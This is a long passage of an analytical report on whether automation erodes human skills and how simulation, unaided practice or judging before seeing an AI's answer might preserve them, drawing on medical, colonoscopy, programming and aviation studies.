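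Screeners who only ever see fictional threats may also learn to assume that a bag is safe once the software reports that nothing in it was planted. Buser and colleagues therefore also recommend frequent covert tests with real items.

Bainbridge's warning about raising the failure rate artificially does not apply to these images, because the planted fault is in the bag and gives the screener no reason to distrust the machine. It would apply to a hospital that planted wrong answers in its diagnostic AI. Doctors could get the same kind of practice more safely outside live work, using old cases whose answers are known.

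The regular accuracy checks on Britain's diabetic-eye graders could also provide this kind of practice if graders saw which images they got wrong and why, as well as their score. A set of old mammograms could work the same way, and could contain more cancers than a reader would normally see in months of screening. This would provide the prompt feedback that unaided practice in medicine usually lacks. But readers who know they are being tested on a set with many cancers will probably look harder than they do in routine screening.

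### Whether the skill carries over

This practice is useful only if people can do in real work what they learned in rehearsal. Most of the evidence comes from medicine. Supporters of simulation can be most confident in citing the result of *Does Simulation-based Medical Education with Deliberate Practice Yield Better Results* (McGaghie, Issenberg and colleagues, 2011), which pooled 14 studies with 633 trainees in total. All 14 used simulators for deliberate practice, in which motivated learners repeat a well-defined task, get precise feedback, and often continue until they reach a set standard. Ten studies compared these trainees with a group that had traditional clinical training, and the other four compared trainees with their own earlier scores.

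Simulator-trained doctors scored higher in every study. The pooled correlation between type of training and score was 0.71 (95 percent confidence interval 0.65 to 0.76). For two groups of equal size, that corresponds to a gap of about two standard deviations, which would put the average simulator-trained doctor ahead of roughly 98 percent of the others.

The effect is large, but most of the studies tested skill on a simulator, on a pig or by computer, and at most four measured performance with real patients. One of these scored trainee surgeons during gallbladder operations, and another used medical records to check how closely doctors followed the guidelines for cardiac arrest. Seven of the 14 studies also had a first author who helped to write the review.

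The comparison may not have been fair either. In *Comment on "Simulation-Based Mastery Learning with Deliberate Practice"*, Walsh (2014) criticised a study of spinal anaesthesia training in which one group had the usual course plus deliberate practice and the other had only the usual course. Walsh found it unsurprising that people who receive more good teaching do better. A study with this design shows that the extra practice helped, but not that a simulator was the best place for it.

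A much larger review suggests that the benefit is smaller where it matters most, in patient outcomes. *Technology-Enhanced Simulation for Health Professions Education* (Cook, Hatala and colleagues, 2011) pooled 609 studies with 35,226 participants, comparing simulator training with no training. Training improved skills in a test setting by about 1.1 standard deviations, behaviour with real patients by about 0.8, and results such as complications and survival by 0.5, based on 32 studies. The lower figure for patients doesn't mean that half of the skill is lost in practice, because different studies measured different things and what happens to a patient depends on much more than the doctor's technique. Two-thirds of the studies also had no comparison group and tested the same people before and after training. Even so, 0.5 is a useful gain, and a better guide to what a hospital might expect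 than the test figure.

Cook and colleagues also found no consistent sign that programmes with more feedback, or with a standard everyone had to reach, worked better than those without. Comparisons between such different studies are weak evidence, but the finding casts some doubt on McGaghie and colleagues' claim that deliberate practice is the key ingredient.

The most striking result with patients comes from simulator training for junior doctors who insert central lines, tubes placed in a large vein that can cause dangerous blood infections. Barsuk, Cohen and Feinglass (2009) studied the effect of this training in *Use of simulation-based education to reduce catheter-related bloodstream infections*. According to Relias Media's *Practice Makes (Almost) Perfect*, infections fell from 3.20 to 0.50 per 1,000 days of catheter use in the medical intensive care unit, where the trained doctors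 worked. In the surgical unit, which served as a comparison, they rose from 4.86 to 5.26. The researchers did not assign doctors or units at random, so something else may have changed in the medical unit. However, the comparison makes a hospital-wide cause less likely, and Barsuk's group later reported a reduction at a second Chicago hospital, according to Northwestern Feinberg School of Medicine.

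These were doctors learning a procedure, whereas automation mostly threatens skills that people already have. *Central line proficiency test outcomes after simulation training versus traditional training* (2017) is slightly more relevant because it included trainees who had already inserted enough lines for their hospital to consider them competent. Five of them (26 percent) failed a proficiency test at the first attempt, a significantly higher failure rate than among trainees who had completed simulator training. So experience on real patients had left unnoticed gaps in their skills. The test used simulation, though, which may have favoured people who had trained that way.

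### Simulation compared with real work

*The Effectiveness of Simulation‐Based Versus Patient‐Based Clinical Education in Nursing* (Prothero, Abdulmohdi and colleagues, 2026) reviews 42 studies, with 5,336 students, that compared simulation with patient-based teaching or varied the mix of the two. In the 21 studies pooled for the direct comparison, students taught by simulation scored 0.96 standard deviations higher than those taught with patients.

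Prothero and colleagues do not trust the size of that figure and rate the evidence as very low quality. Results varied widely between studies, many studies had a high risk of bias, and small studies with disappointing results were probably missing. None of the studies measured what happened to patients. Prothero and colleagues also state that no study had worse outcomes with simulation, but their results include one that seems to. Among its 59 students, the median score for practical skill was 73.1 in a skills laboratory, 81.5 with actors playing patients and 88.6 in clinical practice. They left this study out of the pooled figure because it reported medians.

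The largest trial in the review is more informative than the average. Hayden and colleagues assigned 847 American nursing students to courses in which simulation replaced 10, 25 or 50 percent of clinical hours. Respectively, 88.4, 85.5 and 87.1 percent passed the national licensing exam at the first attempt, with no significant difference between the groups. The clinical work of the 50 percent group was rated slightly higher for overall readiness for practice and slightly lower in children's nursing. However, 19.2 percent of that group left, against 9.3 percent of the group with the least simulation, which could have inflated its results if the weaker students were the ones who left.

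This trial supports using simulation for up to half of the time students would otherwise spend with patients, but not all of it, because every group still did a good deal of real work. It also leaves open whether experienced operators keep their skill better in a simulator or on the job, which is what an airline or a control room most needs to know. Students are still building their skills under close supervision, while a pilot with 10,000 hours already has them and might need only brief reminders, or might need the pressure of real flying that airline training managers say simulators lack.

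### Predictable scenarios and unknown faults

Unlike real work, rehearsal requires someone to choose the scenario, and trainees can often guess what it will be. A crew that knows this year's session includes an engine failure will practise responding to it, but not noticing that something is wrong and working out what it is. The nuclear rules forbid anything that compromises a test, such as leaking its contents, but the list of events in the standard programme is public. Trainers can make sessions less predictable by changing the order of events, combining two faults or running some sessions in which nothing fails.

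Equipment is another limit, though Bainbridge thought its importance depended on the skill being taught. A very primitive simulator can teach the basic behaviour of a process. Simple pictures are enough for learning to recognise some faults, provided the control panel looks different once the process has settled and the operator has time to wait until then. If the operator has to recognise a fault from the way readings change over time, the simulator must reproduce those changes. Only a high-fidelity simulator can teach fast, accurate reactions, so a plant that relies on them has to pay for one. She thought these practised reactions could "buy time" in a fairly fast emergency, but only if operators practised often and the trainers were sure they had covered every category of failure.

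A simulator cannot include a fault that nobody has imagined. Even when engineers can predict a fault that has never happened, they may not know how the plant would respond, so the simulator will show operators the engineers' best guess. Operators who have practised that guess many times could be slower to believe the instruments when the real plant behaves differently.

Bainbridge recommended training operators in general strategies instead of specific responses. She found it ironic that companies train operators to follow instructions and then keep them in the control room to provide intelligence. Trainers can use events unknown to the trainees, who then have to solve a problem instead of recalling a procedure. For example, an instructor might give a crew three conflicting readings and ask them to find out which instrument to trust, without telling them that the session is about a failed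 sensor. The crew members practise checking one reading against another, keeping the process steady while they think, and dropping an explanation that no longer fits. These habits should help them handle a fault that is new to everyone.

This is a good reply in principle, but the medical evidence does little to support it. McGaghie and colleagues state that their review mainly covers procedures, not judgement under pressure, decision-making, situation awareness or teamwork, and that nobody knew whether deliberate practice suits those skills. An operator would need them in an unfamiliar emergency. A simulator can show that a doctor has learned to insert a tube, because there is a correct way to do it. Showing that a crew has become better at handling surprises is much harder, because each scenario can surprise them only once.

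Simulators and real work may therefore be most useful for different things. In *Methods for Preventing the Degradation of Manual Flying Skills*, Leonidov proposes that airline pilots practise recovering from dangerous attitudes in training sessions and regularly fly manually on ordinary flights when conditions are safe. This is a proposal and not a trial, but the division makes sense. Pilots cannot safely practise recovering from a loss of control on a passenger flight, but they can practise ordinary descents there without an expensive simulator.

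## The case for less unaided practice

Practice on the job or in a simulator makes sense only if the skill is worth keeping, and some people doubt that it always is. Where a machine does a task better than a person, they would let the person's skill fade and put the effort into a better machine or a safer way to stop. Others want to keep the skill but think people can maintain it with the machine switched on, provided they commit to a judgement before they see its answer.

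### When the machine is better than the person

The boldest argument for letting skills lapse comes from medicine. In August 2026 Ezekiel Emanuel, a physician and former White House health adviser, argued with three co-authors in the medical journal JAMA that AI alone is likely to give better care than doctors, even doctors who use AI, at tasks that consist mainly of thinking. They list five: getting the relevant information from a patient, drawing up possible diagnoses, choosing tests, prescribing treatment that follows guidelines, and managing chronic disease. They also write in the opening of their essay, which appears online as Khosla Ventures' *Will Autonomous AI Exceed AI-Aided Physicians as the Best Medical Care?*, that keeping a doctor in the loop to correct the AI is "likely to worsen rather than improve" its performance.

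Suppose, for example, that an AI gets 900 of 1,000 diagnoses right. A doctor who reviews them corrects half of the 100 errors but wrongly overturns 1 percent of the right answers, so the review fixes 50 errors and introduces nine new ones. If a later AI gets 999 right, the same doctor can fix at most one error and will introduce about ten. In an interview with Southwick (*Ezekiel Emanuel*, 2026), Emanuel made the same point about an AI that is right 99.9 percent of the time.

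The essay relies partly on a 2024 analysis of 106 studies. According to Physicians Practice's *AI alone may outperform your care team by 2030* (2026), the analysis found that pairing a person with AI helped only where the person was already better than the AI. Doctors may also ignore good advice. A conference report, *Third annual transplant AI symposium*, describes a study of 227 radiologists in which the AI was more accurate than 78 percent of them by one measure. Seeing its output did not improve the radiologists' average accuracy, because they gave it too little weight.

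Emanuel and his co-authors expect the gap between doctors and AI to widen, because AI is improving quickly while reliance on it threatens doctors' skills.

*Augmentation or erosion?* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews two randomised trials of colonoscopy in which AI raised the share of patients found to have an adenoma by about 9 and 14 percentage points. If those results hold, each human-only period harms patients by making their adenomas less likely to be found. Both gains are larger than the six-point fall in unaided detection among doctors who had been using AI. Even if unaided sessions prevented that whole fall, each patient examined in one would lose more chance of detection than a patient examined during an outage would gain. On these figures, a clinic whose AI was down for one day a year could not justify a human-only day every month. The comparison is rough, because the figures come from different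 clinics and a practised doctor may also do better with the AI on.

Most of the evidence for the essay's wider claim comes from simulated cases. Ranji replied in *Insights from Sumant Ranji, MD* that better scores on such tasks need not mean healthier patients. In a randomised trial in Kenyan primary care clinics, an AI aid improved how clinicians documented diagnoses and treatment plans, but it made no difference to how often treatment failed. Two of the essay's four authors also have a commercial interest in AI. Vinod Khosla was an early investor in OpenAI, and his son Neal runs a virtual primary care company. However, many of the trials used models well behind today's best, so they may understate what AI can do.

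*Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes* is harder to reconcile with the essay's argument. Combining the diagnoses of several doctors with those of language models gave more accurate results than either the doctors or the models alone. The doctors contributed separate opinions instead of vetoing the AI's. A doctor's independent opinion can therefore be useful even when the AI is more accurate, but only if the doctor can still make a diagnosis without the AI's help.

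Better test results would not settle another objection. *The promise and perils of AI in medicine* (2025) separates the practical worry about deskilling from the view that exercising some skills is part of a good life, or of caring for someone. The night staff who switched Bainbridge's plant to manual might have shared that view. People who hold it would regret no longer using those skills even if the machine never failed, but they would have to explain why a patient should accept a worse diagnosis for the doctor's fulfilment.

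### What could replace the human fallback

Emanuel's argument covers whether doctors should correct a working AI, but not what a hospital should do when the AI is unavailable. He told Southwick that hospitals hit by power cuts or cyberattacks will need skilled doctors who do not rely solely on AI. An organisation can safely let a skill lapse only if it has a fallback that will not fail along with the machine, or if the work can safely wait until the machine is back.

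Whether work can stop when automation fails depends on how urgent the work is and how long the failure lasts. One AI system checks photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes, without a specialist reading the images. In a trial of 900 people that Sánchez reviews, it detected 87.2 percent of cases and correctly cleared 90.7 percent of people without the disease. If it breaks down, a clinic can usually keep the photographs and process them later in the week. A suspected stroke cannot wait that long. In another trial, software that spots a blocked artery in the brain and alerts the team brought treatment forward by about 11 minutes. A hospital that uses it still needs someone who can read the scan when the software is down.

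An aircraft in flight cannot stop, and a surgeon halfway through an operation cannot always stop safely. A plant that can shut down still needs a shutdown system that does not depend on the failed controller. Bainbridge wanted such a system for processes that are simple and cheap to stop. Where engineers can provide one, it has a clear advantage over a person who last ran the plant by hand two years ago.

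Another option is to have a second machine take over. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that a system of AI agents could replace an agent mid-task if its performance fell below a set level. The first agent would regularly save its partial work so that the replacement could continue from there. The replacement would need no practice sessions. But they warn that relying on a few underlying models creates a single point of failure.

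Suppose two diagnostic systems each miss 5 percent of tumours. If their misses are unrelated, both will miss about one tumour in 400. If they learned from the same images and find the same tumours difficult, they may both miss the same one in 20, and the second system will catch nothing the first missed. Testing each system separately would produce the same scores in either situation, so a hospital has to run both on the same cases and count the errors they share. It also has to check whether they depend on the same network, power supply or company, since an outage at a shared data centre can stop both systems, however accurate they are.

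People can make the same errors as a machine, so a human fallback is not necessarily independent, particularly if the person learned the work from the machine. *Evaluating Artificial Intelligence as a First-Pass Reader in Fundus Photograph Screening* points out that arbitration between an AI and human readers can correct the AI's errors only when the readers do not make them as well.

Operators' manual skills are useful as a fallback only if someone notices that the automation has failed. Hundreds of American hospitals used the Epic Sepsis Model, a program meant to warn of a dangerous reaction to infection, before anyone independent evaluated it. When researchers checked it across 38,455 hospital stays, they found that it missed two-thirds of sepsis episodes, as Sánchez recounts. Doctors saw its alerts one patient at a time, so they were poorly placed to notice the pattern. Comparing the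 alerts with what happened to patients revealed the problem. Another day a month of manual work probably would not have, which supports the case for less unaided practice.

### Whether an unpractised person can check the machine

A milder argument is that people will move on to better work. In *From de‐skilling to up‐skilling*, Oettl, Pruneski and colleagues (2026) compare medical AI with the calculator, which they say freed mathematicians for harder problems. They think worries about deskilling are legitimate only when a machine performs a whole task without oversight. The fall in unaided detection at colonoscopy is evidence against that view, because those doctors used AI only as an aid, although the study's before-and-after design cannot prove that AI caused the fall.

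Oettl and colleagues expect doctors to move on to work that includes checking AI systems, which they say demands deep medical knowledge. That requirement is the main difficulty with letting a skill lapse while keeping the person as a supervisor. Sánchez suggests that the difficulty depends on what the machine produces. A doctor can check a box drawn around a possible growth by looking inside it, but checking a fluent diagnosis of a complicated illness takes much the same reasoning as reaching a diagnosis unaided.

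Sánchez calls this a hypothesis, but it would explain the result of a trial with 50 doctors. Those who could consult the language model GPT-4 had a median score of 76 percent on written cases, against 74 percent for those who could not, even though the model scored 92 percent by itself. The doctors may have been unable to tell when the model was right, but the trial did not test this, and poor prompting could also explain the result.

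Tomašev and colleagues worry about a future in which people can delegate work but cannot accurately judge the results. *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier* (2026) likewise describes verification as a skill that people must deliberately maintain. Emanuel could answer that where AI is reliably better, nobody should be checking each case. That answer is consistent, but a hospital can't use it if it stops practising a skill and still has a doctor sign off every result, because it is then paying for a check that may no longer work.

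### Judging before seeing the answer

The second way to do less unaided work is to keep the AI on but delay its answer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* (2026) describes a protocol in which accountants must record a conclusion, the main evidence for it and a confidence level from 0 to 100 percent before they see the AI's answer. Alternatively, Tomašev and colleagues propose that experts who rule on an AI's work should write a detailed rationale, or describe in advance how the decision might go wrong.

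*Verification Learning Theory* (Trattner, 2026) explains why checking an AI's work could preserve skill. Suppose an AI reports that there is too little evidence to say whether a sports drink helps people who rarely exercise. Someone who trusts the AI can copy the verdict, but someone who examines the evidence sees that the only trial tested trained athletes, and so practises asking whether a study's participants resemble the people the claim is about. In Trattner's model, each such check adds a full unit of strength to the person's memory of the rule, even if they get the answer wrong, while reading the explanation without checking adds only a small fraction of a unit. The strength fades between uses, so how often people check matters more than whether the AI is on when they practise.

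If the model is right, a doctor who judges every case before consulting the AI gets some practice every day, and the patients still benefit from the AI. But Trattner has tested the idea only in simulations. The model also assumes that after every case the doctor gets a correct explanation from a source other than the AI, which most doctors do not.

The best recent experiment on when to consult AI involved 70 American physicians. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2025), in *From Tool to Teammate*, randomly assigned them either to use a customised GPT-4 from the start or to answer first and then consult it. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases based on real patients. The group that answered first averaged 75 percent before seeing the AI's opinion and 82 percent afterwards. The group that had the AI from the start averaged 85 percent. The three-point gap was not statistically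 significant, but the AI-first group scored a statistically significant 8.9 points higher on the final diagnosis and next steps.

Answering before using the AI preserved most of the AI's benefit but may have made physicians somewhat less accurate in the decisions that matter most to a patient. Everett and colleagues recorded accuracy, time spent on each case, the physicians' conversations with the AI and their opinions of it. They did not test the physicians later without the AI, so the trial cannot show whether answering first maintains skill.

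The instructions told the AI to analyse each case before considering the doctor's answer, but the transcripts suggested that the answer influenced its analysis anyway. Giving the AI only the case would be safer. The doctor may also stick to a wrong first answer, a risk that *Human-AI Collaboration in Accounting Judgment* does not rule out.

Experiments that did test learning suggest that it depends partly on what happens after the first answer. Trattner cites three by Gajos and Mamykina (2022), in which people judged the nutrients in meals. Those who decided first and then saw the AI's recommendation with an explanation learned no more than people who were only told whether they were right. People did learn when the AI explained without recommending an answer, so a clinic might do better to show the AI's reasons before its conclusion.

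Reminding people of what they are handing over may also help. *Designing Against Deskilling* (Maier, Schwabe and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment on fractions with 704 people, most of whom practised with an AI that gave full answers only on request. Some regularly saw how much help they had asked for and what that implied for their skill. This feedback roughly halved their odds of asking for a full answer and raised their odds of success on a later unaided test by about half. Awarding more points for using less help had no detectable effect. However, working with fractions is very different from controlling a reactor, and the test followed the practice instead of coming months later.

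Working with AI can teach people skills they keep without it. In *Tool and Trainer?* (2025), people who had full AI help with their first 15 cancer diagnoses were then right 87.7 percent of the time without it, compared with 77.8 percent for people who had never had it. But people can also learn the AI's mistakes. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (Herrera-Poyatos, Peláez-González and colleagues, 2026) discusses medical trainees who took advice from a biased AI and later repeated its bias when working alone. In the logic-puzzle experiment of *How AI Assistance Affects Human Skill Development* (2026), performance with AI systematically overestimated how well people did afterwards without it, so employers should not rely on assisted scores to judge what people have learned.

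Judgement-first work also gives up much of the time that automation saves. *Impact of Artificial Intelligence Assistance on Radiologist Performance* pooled lung-scan studies and found that radiologists took about 78 seconds longer per case when they read each scan before seeing the AI's marks. Showing the marks from the start saved about 11 seconds. Neither figure was statistically significant, so the true effect on reading time is uncertain. The loss could be larger in breast screening, where AI cut the reading workload by 44 percent in a Swedish trial that Sánchez reviews. Requiring radiologists to first read every image as they did before would cancel most of that saving.

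The method also requires a distinct answer that the machine can withhold until the operator has decided. A diagnosis is such an answer, but an autopilot makes small corrections continuously, and a pilot cannot decide on each one first. The pilot could still work out when to begin the descent before looking at the computer's figure, which would practice planning but not manual flying.

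## Does unaided skill decline under automation?

Unaided practice is worthwhile only if people would otherwise lose skill. The most direct test would measure people working unaided, give some of them the automation for a few months, and then measure everyone unaided again. Researchers have rarely done all three. The best-known attempt, in Polish colonoscopy clinics, had no comparison group because every doctor in the study got the automation.

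### The Polish colonoscopy clinics

During a colonoscopy, the doctor watches the bowel wall on a screen while slowly withdrawing a camera, and detection software marks anything that looks like a growth. The usual measure of a doctor's performance is the adenoma detection rate, the share of patients in whom the doctor finds at least one adenoma. Doctors with higher rates prevent more bowel cancer.

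Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, studied four centres that installed AI software in late 2021. They compared colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before installation and the three months after. They excluded each centre's first 100 procedures after installation, when doctors were still getting used to the software. The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and had nearly 28 years' experience on average.

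Before AI arrived, the doctors found adenomas in 226 of 795 patients (28.4 percent). Afterwards, when working without AI, they found adenomas in 145 of 648 patients (22.4 percent). The fall of 6.0 percentage points (95 percent confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) is unlikely to be due to chance, but its size is very uncertain. After adjustment for the patient's age, sex and alarm symptoms such as bleeding, the odds of finding an adenoma were about 31 percent lower than before (odds ratio 0.69, confidence interval 0.53 to 0.89).

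The doctors did not find fewer of the most dangerous growths. Advanced adenomas, the kind most likely to become cancer, averaged 0.062 per colonoscopy before and 0.063 after. The doctors found six cancers before and eight after. Both kinds of growth are too rare for a study of this size to rule out a modest change.

The fall was also uneven. Only four doctors improved, but much of the decline came from the five women, whose detection rate fell from 37.5 to 22.4 percent. The 14 men's rate fell from 25.2 to 22.4 percent, a drop that could be due to chance. Detection fell at all four centres, most at the two with the highest starting rates.

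### Other explanations for the fall

A centre that has an unusually good three months will probably do less well in the next three, even if its doctors are just as skilled. Budzyń and colleagues accept that this effect, called regression to the mean, could explain the large falls at the centres that started high. It could explain the overall fall only if the whole starting period was unusually good, and three months of earlier data cannot show whether it was.

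The patients changed too. On 1 January 2022 Poland suspended its colonoscopy screening programme, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists. They did 1,382 eligible procedures in the later period, against 795 in the earlier one. The later patients were slightly younger, which should lower detection, and more of them were men, which should raise it. Budzyń and colleagues could adjust for both, but much less for the reasons for the examinations, because these were unknown for 35 percent of the earlier patients and 40 percent of the later unaided ones. If the waiting lists held more people with minor complaints, the doctors may have found fewer adenomas because the later patients had fewer. In *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, a review of the study, the Stanford gastroenterologist Zhou (2025) concludes that some differences between the patients probably remained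 after the adjustment.

Sánchez adds season and general trends over time to the list. Most of the earlier examinations took place in autumn and most of the later ones in winter. Without a comparison clinic that did not use AI over the same months, nobody can separate the effect of the software from everything else that changed between September and March.

The doctors may also have looked less carefully. Budzyń and colleagues had no data on withdrawal time, which is how long the doctor spends inspecting the bowel on the way out. A doctor who hurries will miss more. The doctors also knew when the software was off. Budzyń and colleagues favour an explanation closer to reduced effort than to forgetting. They suggest that people who rely on such software become less motivated, focused and responsible when they have to decide without it, and they cite an experiment on mammograms in which doctors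 detected less when they expected AI support.

If doctors find fewer adenomas because they look less hard, extra unaided cases may be the wrong remedy. These doctors still know what an adenoma looks like, and might improve more from a minimum withdrawal time or from seeing their monthly detection rates.

The results with AI switched on are also puzzling. In the later period, the doctors found adenomas in 186 of the 734 patients they examined with AI (25.3 percent), three points below their unaided rate a few months earlier. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised detection by about eight points. If the patients had been similar, the doctors equally careful and the software as helpful as in those trials, the aided rate should have been around 36 percent. A change in the patients or a general drop in attention would have lowered both the aided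 and unaided rates. The software may also have done little in these clinics. Zhou's hospital tried a different system for three months and found adenomas in 40.1 percent of patients with it and 41.8 percent without.

Budzyń and colleagues also conclude from these figures that, in randomised trials, the doctors who work without AI may already have become worse from using it on other patients, which would make the software look more useful than it is. If so, the trials also exaggerate what patients lose by being examined without AI during human-only periods. Zhou considers Budzyń and colleagues' conclusion hard to support until someone checks, trial by trial, whether the unaided doctors had used AI before.

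### Nearly half the work was still unaided

The Polish clinics unintentionally gave their doctors many human-only days. They were taking part in a trial of the software, which, once installed, switched on or off automatically depending on the date of the examination. Doctors did 648 of the 1,382 procedures after installation without AI, or about 47 percent, but their unaided detection was still lower than before.

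The doctors alternated between aided and unaided days, but Budzyń and colleagues do not use this to judge whether unaided practice preserves skill, so any lesson about practice is an inference. One possible lesson is that the alternation failed to protect the doctors' skill. That would weaken the case for the quotas proposed in medicine, because a few unaided cases a month is far less practice than half of a doctor's caseload.

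The other possibility is that the doctors did not lose skill at all, since they were still using it constantly. They did only 18 percent fewer unaided diagnostic procedures than in the earlier period, even without counting the 100 that the study left out at each centre. The true drop in unaided work was probably larger, because the doctors may have lost screening work when the national programme stopped. Still, it is hard to believe that people with decades of experience forgot within three months how to find adenomas while doing nearly half of their examinations without help. A change in patients or in effort seems more likely.

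Alternation might also have helped a little. Perhaps detection would have fallen by ten points if the software had been on every day. Only a comparison with clinics that used AI all the time could show this. Zhou also questions whether all the later unaided patients were randomly assigned to that group.

van de Sande, Sleijfer and colleagues (2025), in *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, a letter that shares the study's title, propose a different reading. When a tool reliably does part of a task, they argue, doctors practise that part less and turn their attention to other parts, such as exposing the whole bowel wall or deciding which growths matter. They call this "skill reallocation" and consider it harmful only if the hospital fails to preserve the skills people need when the AI is absent or wrong. They recommend recording performance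 with and without AI separately, and scheduling deliberate periods with the AI off. The first recommendation would have made the Polish results much easier to interpret. The second gets little support from them, because the clinics already had far more AI-off work than any hospital is likely to schedule.

Budzyń, Romańczyk and Mori replied to van de Sande and colleagues and other correspondents that their study was hypothesis-generating, and they called for trials to test whether the effect is real.

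### Later studies of colonoscopy

The study closest to a replication of the Polish one found no decline in unaided skill. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) followed 13 doctors at three Norwegian clinics through 5,013 colonoscopies. Each doctor worked without AI, then with it, then without it again, aiming for at least 100 procedures in each phase. Yuichi Mori worked on both studies, so rivalry between research groups does not explain the different results.

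The six experienced doctors found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more in 28.3 percent of patients before they had AI, 26.7 percent while they used it and 27.2 percent after it was removed. The best estimate is therefore a fall of about one percentage point from the first phase to the last. The odds ratio for the last phase against the first was 0.93, with a confidence interval from 0.76 to 1.12. At the bottom of that range, detection would have fallen from 28 to about 23 percent, so the trial does not rule out a loss nearly as large as the Polish one.

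The Norwegian doctors used AI for a whole phase, while the Polish doctors alternated between working with and without it. If lack of practice had caused the decline in Poland, the Norwegians should have declined at least as much. They apparently did not, which is another reason to suspect that the patients, the season or the doctors' effort explains the Polish result.

The two studies are not perfectly comparable, however. The Norwegian measure left out polyps smaller than 5 millimetres, which are easy to overlook, so a doctor could have become worse at finding them without any effect on the score. The study also pooled all of a doctor's procedures after the AI was removed, so the average would largely hide a temporary drop in detection over, say, the first 20 patients.

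*Artificial intelligence-supported polyp detection (CADe) at colonoscopy* (2026), a letter discussing a Japanese study by Okumura and colleagues, reports that detection without AI kept improving over three years, especially among the better performers, in a setting where doctors also used AI. According to the letter, this suggests deskilling may be less of a problem with continuous exposure, at least in Japan.

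The letter also raises a different worry about the same data. Doctors working without AI found significantly more large adenomas than doctors using it, and more than twice the rate of invasive cancer. The letter suggests that the software may distract doctors with trivial growths. The study was observational, so the difference could come from which patients were examined with AI, although the letter describes the two groups as well matched. If the worry is justified, the adenoma detection rate is a poor guide to either aided or unaided skill, because it counts a patient with one tiny adenoma the same as a patient with a large one.

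*Bridging the Precancerous Gap in Colorectal Cancer*, a recent review, calls the evidence on deskilling inconsistent. That is fair, but the Norwegian trial deserves more weight than the Polish study because it was planned in advance, measured the same doctors three times and covered more unaided procedures (3,274 against 1,443). On present evidence, a large loss of skill among experienced colonoscopists is possible but unlikely.

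### Failing to learn and forgetting

The seven less experienced Norwegian doctors, who had each done between 100 and 1,000 colonoscopies, did benefit from AI, finding polyps of 5 millimetres or more in 39.5 percent of patients with it, compared with 31.9 percent before. Pedersen and colleagues had expected the gain to last after the AI was removed, but once they adjusted for differences between the doctors, detection was about the same as before AI (odds ratio 1.03, 0.79 to 1.34). This estimate is rough because three of the seven did 25 or fewer procedures in the final phase.

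These doctors' scores from before the AI show that their results dropped because they lost the software's help, not because their own skill declined. A manager who saw only their results with the AI and then without it might mistake the drop for deskilling.

*How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (Shen and Tamkin, 2026) isolates the failure to learn more clearly. The study recruited 52 people who regularly used the programming language Python but had never used Trio, a library of ready-made code for running several tasks at once. They had up to 35 minutes to complete two small programming tasks with Trio. Half could ask an AI assistant that could write the full solution, and the other half had no AI. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

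The AI group scored an average of 4.15 points lower on the 27-point quiz, a gap that Shen and Tamkin report as 17 percent. The largest difference was on questions about finding errors in code. People without AI had run into more errors during the tasks and had to fix them alone, which probably taught them how to find them. The AI group was not significantly faster overall, partly because some people spent up to 11 minutes writing questions to the assistant.

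This experiment is evidence of never-skilling (failing to acquire a skill) rather than skill loss, because the participants had never known Trio and took the quiz straight after the tasks. More than half of them had at least seven years of programming experience, and the group without AI scored higher at every level of experience, so using AI can keep experienced programmers, as well as beginners, from learning something new.

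How people used the assistant seems to matter. The four who had it write the code averaged 39 percent on the quiz, while the seven who asked only conceptual questions and fixed their own errors averaged 65 percent. These groups are tiny, and because participants chose their own approach, the better scorers may already have been keener to learn.

Assistance does not always hinder learning. *When the Scaffold Stays On* (2026) cites a study by Brynjolfsson and colleagues in which call-centre workers who had used AI stayed faster during outages, apparently because they had learned some of what it suggested.

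Nobody yet knows whether using AI improves or erodes doctors' unaided skill at colonoscopy. *Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Colonoscopy Improves Adenoma Detection by Trainee and Less-Experienced Endoscopists* pooled five randomised trials with 3,158 patients and found that AI helped less experienced doctors find more adenomas. It names the effect of training with AI on later unaided performance as the priority for research. Workplaces are unlikely to find the answer unless they study it deliberately, because, as *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026) argues, the data companies collect on AI use reveal much more about how people apply existing skills than about whether they are forming new ones.

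### Pilots who fly with automation

Airline pilots learned to fly by hand before they spent years supervising automation, so they are a better group for studying forgetting. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*, Casner, Geven and colleagues (2014) tested 16 working Boeing 747 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours each. In a simulator, the pilots flew an arrival, an approach and a missed approach (an abandoned landing) with different parts of the automation switched off.

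The 16 pilots mostly handled the aircraft well. During the arrival, with both the autopilot and the flight director off, they strayed off course on one of 48 occasions, missed an assigned speed by more than 10 knots on seven, and missed an assigned altitude by more than 300 feet on five. They did worse in the hectic missed approach, where they missed 12 of 32 speed assignments in one of the two hand-flown conditions. Only two of the pilots said they ever practised with all of these systems off.

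The pilots did much worse at the mental work the flight computer normally does. Casner and colleagues took away the computer that tracks the aircraft along its route and asked the pilots to navigate with radio beacons. Nearly all could still tune a beacon and fly to it. But four pilots read a required descent from the chart, said it aloud and then failed to make it. Seven misjudged the point for abandoning the landing by two nautical miles or more, and three went below the minimum safe altitude for the approach. Only one pilot completed the exercise without a navigation error.

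Casner and colleagues also made instruments fail after secretly disabling the system that warns of such failures. The pilots almost always noticed something odd but did not always diagnose the problem. When one altimeter gave false readings, 12 of the 16 followed it away from their assigned altitude, although a working altimeter was in view. When all the airspeed readings were wrong, 15 flew slowly enough to set off the stall warning, eight of them at least four times.

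Nobody had tested the same pilots years earlier, so the experiment alone cannot establish that manual skills last while thinking skills fade, as the results are often summarised. The thinking skills may have been weaker because they had gone completely unused. Every pilot handles the controls for at least a few minutes per flight, and 11 of the 16 sometimes practised with the autopilot off, but none had recently practised navigating by beacon.

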